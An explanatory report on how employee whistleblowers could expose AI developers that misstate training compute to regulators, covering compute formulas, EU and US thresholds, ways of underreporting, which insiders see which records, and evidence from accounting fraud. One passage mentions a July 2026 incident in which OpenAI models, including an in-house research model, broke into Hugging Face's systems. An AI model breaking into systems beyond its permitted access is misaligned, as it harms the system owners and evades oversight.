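# Employee whistleblowing as a check on reported AI training compute

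## Training compute reports and the ways they can be false

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Large models require so many that developers write the totals as powers of ten. A single Nvidia H100, a common training chip, would take nearly 800 years to perform 10^25 operations at a typical working speed, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips and finish in a few months.

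Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now use training compute to decide which developers carry extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains that the measure is appealing because developers can estimate it before training begins, it tracks the money spent, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The link between compute and capability has weakened as developers get more out of the later stages of training, but Erben and colleagues still regard compute as the best measure available before a model is in use.

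Developers report their own training compute, and outsiders rarely have the records needed to check the figure. Insiders such as employees, contractors, and staff at companies that supply or rent out the chips may have those records. An insider who deliberately reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower. How much whistleblowers could do depends on what developers must disclose, who receives the disclosure, and how it can be false.

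### Two ways to calculate the number

One method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run each token forward through the model and about four to run the error backward, which works out how each parameter should change. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so P should count only those.

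Erben and colleagues test the shortcut formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. This is about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 operations given by a detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts.

The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

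N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The weakest part of a training compute estimate is utilisation, which Erben and colleagues say usually ranges from 20% to 60% for language models. An outsider who knows the exact cluster and dates, but not the utilisation, is therefore left with a factor of three uncertainty. Chips also run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so anyone who uses the peak speed for the wrong format can be off by a factor of two without intending to deceive.

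The two methods give similar results when developers have disclosed all the inputs, but Erben and colleagues report disagreements of up to a factor of two when analysts have had to guess some of them.

### What developers must state, and who sees it

In the European Union, developers must report a figure for training compute to the regulator. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model with such capabilities is classified as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

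The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, consolidated in July 2026, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will, which can be before training has finished. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, begins. The notification should give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold need not notify the Commission, but should keep tracking compute in case the total later passes the threshold.

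Under Annex XI of the Act, providers' technical documentation must also include the computational resources used in training (such as the number of operations), the training time and the energy consumption. This duty covers providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 operations as well, with an exemption for some open-source models. According to the *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's Code of Practice, providers hand over the items meant for the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises them) or for national authorities only on request.

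According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider just for answering a request inaccurately. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

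California and New York set a higher threshold and attach fewer requirements to it. In both states, a developer that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" with specific duties. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, does not list training compute among the things developers must publish or file. The public report on a new model covers such things as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers, those with at least $500 million in annual revenue, must also add summaries of their risk assessments and file a statement with the state naming their owners, addresses and contacts.

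California's SB 53, with which New York aligned its own law, also appears not to require developers to report their training compute. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare the frontier laws and find that California receives confidential risk summaries and incident reports, but no compute figure. They also find that California has no register of covered developers, and that neither state can independently verify what developers tell it. Developers therefore decide for themselves whether they have crossed the 10^26 threshold. In these two states, a false compute figure is less of a concern than a developer that has crossed the threshold and acts as if it had not.

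In Europe, developers send the declared figure (the compute that a developer states to a regulator or the public) to the Commission, which has committed to keeping business secrets confidential. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but does not require the list to include compute. Few developers publish the figure voluntarily, and Erben and colleagues call such reporting unusual.

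Insiders can more easily spot and report a false figure if the company publishes it. Every engineer who worked on the run can then compare it with what they remember, and rivals and academics can examine it too. If the company reports the figure only to Brussels, an engineer may know the true count but not know that the company declared something else.

### How wrong an honest figure may be

The European Commission's guidelines let providers choose their method, so long as the result is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Providers should also record their assumptions and the uncertainty. A reported figure of 2.3 × 10^25 is therefore compatible with a true total from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

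A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 will not notify, yet the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold but within the margin of error. The same can happen with any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the threshold. An insider who discovers that a model actually crossed 10^25 may therefore have found an ordinary estimation error.

If a developer has an exact count from its logs but reports a figure 20% lower, the figure is false on the more natural reading of the Commission's 30% margin. The Commission allows the margin because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, and this developer already has one. The company's lawyers could still argue that the gap is small enough to be allowed. If the gap is well beyond 30%, the chip logs are enough to show that the figure is wrong, though not that anyone lied. Within the margin, the case would depend on what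 the people who prepared the estimate believed, so a message about choosing a convenient figure would be stronger evidence than the logs.

Honest reporting can also look like fraud to somebody who sees only part of the records, for two reasons. First, a notification sent before training is a forecast, and the run may use more or less compute than planned. Second, the guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, the figure covers only the computation that directly updated the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the provider must count all the computation that contributed to its capabilities. One model can therefore have two different correct totals.

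### Three ways to deceive

The simplest kind of false report understates the compute used for a run that the regulator knows about. The developer acknowledges the model but underreports the number of chips, the training time, the utilisation or the number of tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates, compare them with each other and with the energy consumed, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This should catch blunders, but it will not catch a competent liar, because the developer supplies every input. If it halves both the token count and the utilisation, the two estimates will still match, and both will be too low. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that direct verification would require the regulator, or someone it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

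An undeclared run is one that the developer should have reported or counted but did not, so there is no figure for it to check. Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a systemic-risk model that nobody notified, but only after the Commission becomes aware of it. If the model is on sale, Erben and colleagues suggest using its test scores to estimate how much compute it probably needed. Outsiders have no such clues about a model that never leaves the company. This gap worries Kwon and Casper, who point out that regulators cannot find out for themselves what systems a company runs internally.

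It is unsettled whether the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only in-house. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may, and starts from a case in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model used only in-house. Kwon and Casper also read the Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for those that exist solely for scientific research. An insider could therefore report a hidden in-house run accurately and still face a dispute over whether the company had to notify anyone.

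The hardest kind of false report to identify is one that omits training work that should count. Every figure it lists may be accurate, but the total is still too low. The guidelines require providers to include, for example, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation behind all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned. People can honestly disagree about whether some work should count, but a developer could also mislabel work to keep it out of the total, such as by recording part of the training as an experiment or attributing the synthetic data to another project.

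Comparing the two formulas does not reveal an omitted stage, because the developer leaves out that stage's chips and tokens together. The 30% margin may also hide the omission. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the stage after the main run. If a company with the same split left out post-training, it would declare 80% of its true total. The true total would then be 25% above the declared figure, which is within the margin. The rules plainly require the company to count post-training, but a regulator who checked only the size of the error would find nothing to object to.

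A developer gains most from understating its training compute when the true figure is just above a threshold, because a small reduction then removes a whole set of duties. Llama 3.1's training compute was already nearly four times the European threshold in 2024, and for a developer at that scale or above, underreporting by 30% would not change its legal status. The largest companies have more to gain from hiding an entire training run.

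It is not known whether any developer has misreported its training compute to a regulator. Erben and colleagues describe under-reporting and undeclared runs as ways a provider might escape the systemic-risk duties, but their discussion of verification does not rest on a proven case. There has been little time for a case to emerge in Europe, because the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Evidence on how well insiders expose false figures therefore has to come from older fields, mainly accounting and vehicle emissions.

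### Whistleblowers, leakers and witnesses

In practice, a whistleblower is an insider who has access to the records through work and deliberately makes a report to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator, a compliance officer or a member of the company's board. The whistleblower does not have to be right, and the report is a tip until somebody has checked it.

A leaker also gives away confidential information, but without reporting a wrong to anyone who could put it right. An engineer who tells a friend at a rival firm how many chips the next model will use is leaking, even if the number later helps an analyst spot a false declaration. Disclosures to journalists are harder to classify, because a newspaper cannot fine a company or inspect a data centre but can embarrass a regulator into doing so. Most people would call an employee who gives a reporter proof of a false filing a whistleblower,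 but the law can be stricter about who received the information and why. SB 53 and the AI Act both come with whistleblower protections that do not cover every disclosure.

When an employee answers an inspector's questions, the inspector has chosen the subject and the employee usually speaks for the company. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to prepare for the AI Office's requests with clear internal ownership, legal review and accuracy checks, so several people will normally have reviewed a written reply before it is sent. A whistleblower's report does not need their review, and according to Mätzler, the AI Office now has a separate tool for receiving such reports. The same person can fill both roles, for instance by helping with the official reply and then reporting what it left out.

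Inspectors can investigate an understated figure by asking how the company arrived at it. A training run they have never heard of is harder to investigate, because someone has to tell them about it unprompted before they can ask questions.

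## Which insiders can see a false figure, and how precisely

To recognise a false compute figure, an insider has to know roughly how much compute the run used and what figure the developer declared. Many people at a large developer have some evidence of a run's compute. Few of them see the declared figure, especially in Europe, where the European Commission requires providers to file their documents through a confidential platform called EU SEND. The staff who file them know the figure, but they may have taken the numbers behind it from colleagues without checking them.

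An engineer who worked on an undeclared run knows that it happened, but usually does not know what the company told the regulator. Most engineers would probably assume that the legal department had handled the reporting.

### How many people could know

Developing a large model takes hundreds of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the contributors listed in the papers on three models to see how many staff might be able to report a violation. There were 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies described 85, 222 and 712 of them, respectively, as core contributors.

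The contributor lists leave out many possible witnesses. OpenAI's does not appear to include the Microsoft staff who helped with the computing infrastructure, and Baker and colleagues note that the lists probably also miss data-centre workers, suppliers' staff and product teams. The lists also include many people who would make poor witnesses. Someone who filtered training data or wrote safety tests may not know how long the cluster ran. Each company also decides whom to list, so the totals do not show that Google had over four times as many witnesses as OpenAI.

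The number of witnesses also depends on what the developer is hiding. Baker and colleagues, who are concerned with how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules, list the kinds of employee who would know about different violations:

- If a developer makes a false declaration about work it admits to, the people who would know are the researchers and engineers who did the work, the managers and officials who ordered or coordinated the deception, and anyone who helped to defeat technical checks.
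- If it secretly uses a known cluster, the staff who manage the cluster may know too.
- If it hides a whole data centre, the witnesses also include construction, maintenance and security workers, the suppliers of chips and energy, the people who designed the cluster, and finance, procurement and legal staff.

Understating the figure therefore requires the fewest accomplices. The training run goes ahead as usual, and the false figure appears in a document that most of the people involved in the run never read.

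Baker and colleagues mention finance staff only in connection with hidden data centres, but their lists are not meant to be complete. A finance analyst who saw the declared figure could also expose a large understatement, as the worked example below shows.

### What each role can see

The table applies the same idea to a company that files a compute figure. The last column is a judgement about a typical large developer that has not published its figure.

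| Role | Records | Falsehoods the records could expose | Sees the declared figure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training engineers | Job logs, model size, token counts | Understated figure, undeclared run, omission of their own team's work | Rarely |
| Cluster operators | Utilisation dashboards, schedules of jobs and chips | Understated figure, undeclared run | Rarely |
| Finance and procurement staff | Invoices, rental contracts, purchase orders, project budgets | Large understatement, undeclared run with its own budget or hardware | Rarely |
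| Power and site staff | Meter readings, power bills, maintenance records | Hidden data centre, very large understatement | Almost never |
| Cloud provider's staff | Number of chips rented, dates, bills | Large understatement, undeclared run on rented chips | Almost never |
| Staff who prepare the report | Drafts, assumptions, calculations, messages about the method | Omitted work, understated figure if they can check the inputs | Yes |
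| Executives | Budgets, project approvals, summaries of the filing | All three, usually without the detail | Usually |

Training engineers have the most direct evidence. They know the number of parameters and tokens, which is all the 6PD shortcut needs, and their job logs record how long the run lasted and how many chips it used. Large developers divide up the work, though, so the engineers behind the main pre-training run may not know how much synthetic data another team generated for it. A member of that team is best placed to notice that the reported total omits their work, but only if they see how the company calculated it.

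What engineers know also depends on when they worked at the developer. Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's knowledge of its compute grows. Three to twelve months before training, planners know the approximate size of the model and the most compute they could have available. They finalise the set-up between a few days and two weeks before the start. Nobody knows the total for certain until the run ends, typically after two to six months. An engineer who resigns halfway through the run can therefore describe the planned compute but not the final figure.

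Engineers can also be badly wrong about their own run. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a training job at Nvidia whose software reported 54% utilisation, while readings from the chips gave 26%. Part of the model worked on a compressed version of the data, but the software counted its operations as if the data were uncompressed. After a correction, the software reported 18%. An engineer who trusted the 54% figure would have believed the run used about three times as much compute as it did, and would have mistaken an honest declaration for a large understatement.

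Cluster operators can measure utilisation without seeing the training code. Pedersen and colleagues multiply two readings from each chip. The first is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units, which do nearly all the arithmetic in training, are busy. The second is the clock speed as a share of its maximum. If the units are busy in half the cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40%.

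This works well for large jobs. Pedersen and colleagues compared their measure with the utilisation that the training software reported in 608 jobs. For jobs on 768 chips or more, the average gap was less than five percentage points at every cluster size. Their method also covers jobs that don't report their own utilisation. When they reviewed Nvidia's internal clusters, only about 20% of the workloads reported it.

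Operators can often connect such readings to a particular run. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), researchers recorded the power, activity and clock speed of every allocated chip in an academic cluster each second, along with the job's name and ID from the scheduling software. With records like these, an operator could add up a run's compute chip by chip. The operator would still have to ask the engineers which number format the run used, because the chips' peak speed depends on it. A job's name may also give little idea of its purpose.

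Finance and procurement staff see what the developer paid. Cloud companies generally charge by the chip-hour, so an invoice may list the chip-hours, and if it doesn't, an analyst can divide the bill by the price per chip-hour. If the developer owns its chips, purchase orders show how many it bought but not how long each training run used them. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), frontier companies probably track their compute meticulously to control costs and plan ahead, and the main difficulty is sorting it by use. Outsiders can sometimes do this roughly. Epoch AI, a research group, has separated spending on research compute from spending on other compute at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. A finance team should be able to split the spending by project.

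Power and site staff have less precise evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could use the energy reaching a data centre to make a reasonable estimate of how many operations it performed. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They would multiply the power by the number of operations per unit of energy, but that number depends on the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and how much data the chips move around. They think the result may only be a set of possible totals, with one if the chips were training a model and another if they were answering users' queries.

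A power bill is therefore most useful for challenging a claim that a site is idle or much smaller than it is. If the site is secret, guards, electricians and suppliers become important witnesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to their owners, and estimates that further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. On this evidence, hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible, and whistleblowers could help to find them. Baker and colleagues add that disguising a data centre may require specialist contractors, whose staff could also report it. But electricians would notice nothing unusual if a developer hid a training run on a known cluster.

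Staff at a cloud provider know how many chips the developer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues think providers could verify a customer's compute without seeing proprietary information. Staff have more difficulty establishing what the developer did with the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that virtualisation, the software that divides machines between customers, hides low-level readings and prevents anyone from attributing the compute to a particular use. If the developer rents from several providers, each provider's staff see only part of the total.

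The people who prepare the report, unlike most engineers, know the declared figure and how the company justified it. Erben and colleagues recommend that a notification include the hardware for each phase of training, the expected utilisation, the assumptions behind the estimate, the longest and shortest planned durations, and a timeline. Preparers who have these details can spot a missing phase if they know it took place. But if an engineering manager gives the preparers a false utilisation figure, they may file a false report in good faith.

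Executives are likely to know both the approximate scale of the run and the declared figure, because they approve the budget and may sign off the filing. They may also have ordered the deception, but *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) gives some reason to think that some executives might still report it. In its cases, which span 15 industries, over 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. The cases come from public sources, so they miss people who reported quietly, and the 80% figure does not separate executives from mid-level employees. The best witness to a false compute figure may be a mid-level manager who planned the run's compute and later answered the legal team's questions about it.

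### When the declared figure is less than a third of the truth

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100-class chips for 90 days. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what frontier developers typically use. Each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the total is:

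100,000 × (7.8 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

The developer declares 0.9 × 10^26, just under the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

A cluster operator knows the number of chips and the dates, but knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%. The operator's estimate is therefore 2.3–3.8 × 10^26. Even the bottom of this range is more than twice the declared figure, so the operator can rule out the declared figure without an exact measurement.

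But the operator needs evidence for the 30% utilisation figure. The declared figure would be correct if utilisation had been about 12%, and the developer would have stayed below 10^26 operations only if it had been below about 13%. Utilisation that low is poor but possible. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35–50% as healthy, yet they measured an average of about 20% across Nvidia's internal clusters, and nine jobs on 5,888 chips in their sample averaged only 14%. An operator who has seen the dashboards can rule out 12%, but one who has only read that large training runs are efficient can't be as sure.

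A finance analyst has a bill of $432 million for the same run but does not know the number of chips. If the price was between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour, the bill covers 144–288 million chip-hours. (The true number is 216 million, at $2 each.) Using the operator's range of utilisation, the analyst estimates 1.5–5.1 × 10^26. This range is much wider than the operator's, but it also excludes 0.9 × 10^26.

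The assumption to check here is the hourly rental price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. At $6.98 and 30% utilisation, $432 million would buy only about 0.7 × 10^26 operations, and the declared figure would be plausible. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also reports a 40% rise in H100 rental prices, and an analyst who applied the new price to an older contract would underestimate the chip-hours by nearly 30%. The analyst can rule out the declared figure if the price was below about $5.10 an hour, and the rental contract should show whether it was.

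A power engineer could reach the same conclusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which comes to about 280 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. An engineer who knows the chip model could work out from that energy about the same number of chip-hours as the operator's records show. Chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so an engineer unsure of the chips' age by a year either way would get a range of about 1.4–6.2 × 10^26, and the declared figure would still be too low. The 130 megawatts is a datasheet value, and a working cluster will often draw less, so the engineer is more likely to underestimate the compute than to overestimate it.

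Each of the three needs to see the declared figure and to know that the chips, the money or the energy went into this run. They don't need to know anything about the model.

### When the declared figure is only slightly too low

Now suppose the true total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer declares 0.95 × 10^26. The same cluster would take about 32 days. With utilisation between 30% and 50%, the operator's estimate is 0.8–1.4 × 10^26. This range includes both the declared figure and the 10^26 threshold, so the operator cannot tell from it whether the declaration is false or whether the run crossed the threshold. The finance analyst and the power engineer have wider ranges and can tell even less.

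To find the error, an insider has to distinguish the true utilisation of 40% from the 34.5% that the declared figure implies. Measurements from the chips can be precise enough for this. Pedersen and colleagues followed a pre-training project on 6,144 chips for 711 hours, and on average the chip readings agreed with the software's figure to within one percentage point. An operator who had utilisation measurements for the whole run could therefore tell that the chips did more than 0.95 × 10^26 operations.

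That might still not prove the declared figure false, because the chips may do more arithmetic than the model requires. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If the chips run every token forward through the model a second time, they perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or a third more. The gap in this example is only 16%, so recomputation could account for all of it. For this reason, Baker and colleagues distinguish utilisation based on the operations the model needs from utilisation based on all the operations the hardware performs.

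The report's workings would show which count the developer used and which inputs it entered. Someone with both the workings and the logs could therefore spot an entry of 34.5% where the dashboard showed 40%. To catch an understatement of this size, a reporting programme needs either to hear from the few people who can see the workings or to let people with the logs see the declared figure.

Publishing the figure would help only if it included enough digits. The disclosure index described in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) calls for training compute to one significant figure, but 0.95 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26 both round to 1 × 10^26. The European guidelines call for two significant figures, which would preserve the difference.

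In Europe, even a well-documented tip might lead to no action, because the true total is within 30% of the declared figure and the model is far above the 10^25 threshold on either figure. In California, the same error would determine whether the developer had crossed the 10^26 threshold. Insiders who can detect such an error are therefore most useful where the declared figure is close to a threshold, and it would make sense for a regulator to identify them in those cases first.

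### Innocent reasons for a gap

If an insider finds that a cluster performed far more operations than the developer declared, the excess may be ordinary research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final training runs accounted for only 10–23% of research compute spending at three AI companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

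This could change what the $432 million bill implies about the final run. If the bill covers all the developer's research and the final run took 10–23% of it, the run used only about 0.3–0.7 × 10^26 operations, less than the declared 0.9 × 10^26. The run's share of operations would probably be somewhat higher than its share of spending because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, a finance analyst who has only a company-wide total can't show that the declared figure is false.

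Direct measurements show a similar pattern. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that counting only the final runs of the models it measured would understate their environmental impact by a factor of roughly five. Development work's share of compute was lowest in pre-training, where it was still 68.5%.

Failed runs are common, but they may not explain a large gap. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports 1,472 failed runs during the development of Moshi, a speech model. Only four of them used more than one GPU-year, the work of one chip for a year. The developers also ran 80 ablation studies, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see its effect, and 13 of those exceeded a GPU-year. Failed runs and ablation studies each used about a tenth of the development compute. Moshi is much smaller than a frontier model, so the proportions may differ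 at that scale. But if a frontier developer attributes a gap of 2 × 10^26 operations to failed runs, an insider can reasonably expect the logs to contain some very large failed jobs.

A cluster may also have run finished models for customers or staff, which is called inference. Power bills and cluster-wide averages include this work along with the training. Someone with the job logs can usually separate the two, but the label "inference" does not show whether the work counts towards training compute. Generating synthetic training data is also inference, and it often counts, so someone has to know what happened to the output to decide.

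In the first example, the declared figure is right only if about 70% of the chips' work over the 90 days was something other than countable training. An operator can check this. If one job occupied all 100,000 chips for the whole period, experiments and inference on the same cluster cannot explain the gap, but a failed first attempt might. If the developer abandoned the run after 60 days and started again, the bill would cover all 90 days, while the final model might use nothing from the first 60. People could argue over whether an abandoned attempt at the main run is one of the failed experiments that the European guidelines exclude.

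Ruling out all of these explanations often requires knowledge from more than one person. The operator knows which jobs ran, the engineers know which of them contributed to the model, and the people who prepared the report know which of them the company counted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that organisations periodically submit statements of compliance with bans on certain research, signed by, for example, five or more employees from different divisions. A version for compute figures could require signatures from an engineer, an operator and someone in finance. This would be inexpensive and would make honest mistakes easier to catch, but Scher expects that a highly competent adversary could get around such statements.

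A whistleblower does not have to rule out every innocent explanation before reporting. If they name three jobs that contributed to the model and that they think were not counted, an investigator has something to check, even if the whistleblower turns out to be wrong about one of them. Reporting only that the company's computing bill seems too high for the declared figure is less useful, because the same could be said of almost any developer.

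### How automation could reduce the number of witnesses

Training engineers and cluster operators have the most precise evidence, and AI companies are trying to automate much of their work. Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans were still important in AI research but that the balance would probably shift substantially within several years. Once AI systems are good enough at research, a developer would still need chips but might not need human experts. Pedersen and colleagues describe an Nvidia service that monitors large training jobs and takes corrective action by itself, work that used to require an engineer to look at the logs.

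Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even if AI systems can do all the engineering, such as leaders, the workers who build and maintain data centres, and the staff who oversee how the company uses its models. A data-centre manager or a finance analyst might still recognise that 0.9 × 10^26 was far too low for a cluster that had run at full load for three months. But they could not tell 0.95 from 1.1 × 10^26, and they would struggle to rule out the innocent explanations without an engineer to say what each job was for.

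If AI agents took over the engineering work, undeclared runs on known clusters would probably lose the most witnesses. Such a run currently needs engineers who know what they are training. With agents doing that work, the cluster would look as busy as usual to the site staff, and perhaps only a few executives and operators would know what it was doing. Omitted work could also become harder to notice. People who spend months generating synthetic data remember doing it, but if agents generate the data as one step in a longer job, perhaps nobody would think of it as a separate stage that the company should have counted.

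Automation could also help a regulator. Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring employees. Baker and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could remove that behaviour or never add it, but the people who made that choice could report it. The requirement would protect better against a careless developer than against one where a few trusted people control the training.

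The contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how many people could work out a run's compute at the end of 2026. A regulator could ask each developer how many employees can open the job logs for its largest runs, how many can see the calculation behind the declared figure, and how many can do both. If those numbers fell from one year to the next, the regulator would have a reason to rely less on whistleblowers and more on its own access to the records.

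## Insider tips in the detection of accounting fraud

Accounting offers the best evidence on how often insiders expose false figures. As with training compute, the company calculates the figures from its own records, and outsiders mostly have to trust them. But listed companies also publish their accounts and pay independent auditors to check them, so researchers can compare what insiders catch with what everyone else does.

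### Who exposes fraud at large companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each large American corporate fraud. They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004 and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. After they removed suits that looked frivolous, including those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, 216 cases remained. Since these companies settled before any verdict, some of the "frauds" may have been gross negligence or mistakes.

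The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the scandal. In 64 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem. The other 152 break down as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
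| Journalists and academics | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Employees exposed as many frauds as auditors and the SEC, the US financial regulator, combined. But this was only about one in six of the cases that outsiders or employees exposed, and 12% of all 216 cases.

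In these figures, Dyck and colleagues credit whoever acted first. They attribute the exposure of the energy company Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although the press usually calls Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, the whistleblower. They also acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts in the table. The 17% therefore probably understates how often an insider's information mattered.

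Access to information seems to explain part of the employees' success. In the researchers' statistical model, groups without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud, though the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. With that weighting, the media's share of detections rose to nearly a quarter, perhaps because a big scandal justifies months of investigation. Frontier AI developers also attract many journalists, but journalists investigating training compute may have no equivalent of a company's accounts to start from.

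### Why fraud examiners report more tips

Tips play a much larger role in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. The report covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and so exposed about 24% of the frauds. The true share could be a little higher, because 14% of tips were anonymous and some of those may have come from employees.

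Most of these cases are very different from falsified accounts. The ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by misusing the employer's resources or assets. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of assets, for example through false invoices, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, whereas in Dyck and colleagues' sample the median company and its associates paid $34 million in fines and settlements.

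The two studies also count different events. Dyck and colleagues exclude frauds that the company itself revealed from their percentages, while the ACFE includes tips that stayed inside the company. When whistleblowers in the ACFE's cases bypassed formal channels such as hotlines, they most often went to their direct supervisor. That makes sense if a colleague is stealing from the company, since the supervisor will usually want to know, but it is less promising if the supervisor helped to prepare the false figure.

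A developer that understates its training compute does so for its own benefit, like a company that inflates its profits. The 17% figure from large public companies is therefore a better guide than the ACFE's 43%, even though it is two decades older.

In the ACFE's data, organisations with a hotline or similar channel for tips had a median loss of $100,000 and took 11 months to detect a fraud, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Some of this difference may reflect better management at companies that set up hotlines. External audits detected no more than 3% of the frauds, although 83% of the victims had their accounts externally audited.

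### How much fraud nobody catches

Both studies include only frauds that somebody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest audit firms. Andersen audited Enron, and the scandal over Enron's accounts that broke in late 2001 destroyed both companies. About a fifth of large listed companies had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, and journalists, short sellers and the companies' own boards were also suspicious.

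The researchers looked at frauds that had begun before the scandal, when nobody could have anticipated this scrutiny. They made two assumptions: Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The normal chance of detection is then:

detection rate = share of other companies with an exposed fraud ÷ share of Andersen's former clients with an exposed fraud

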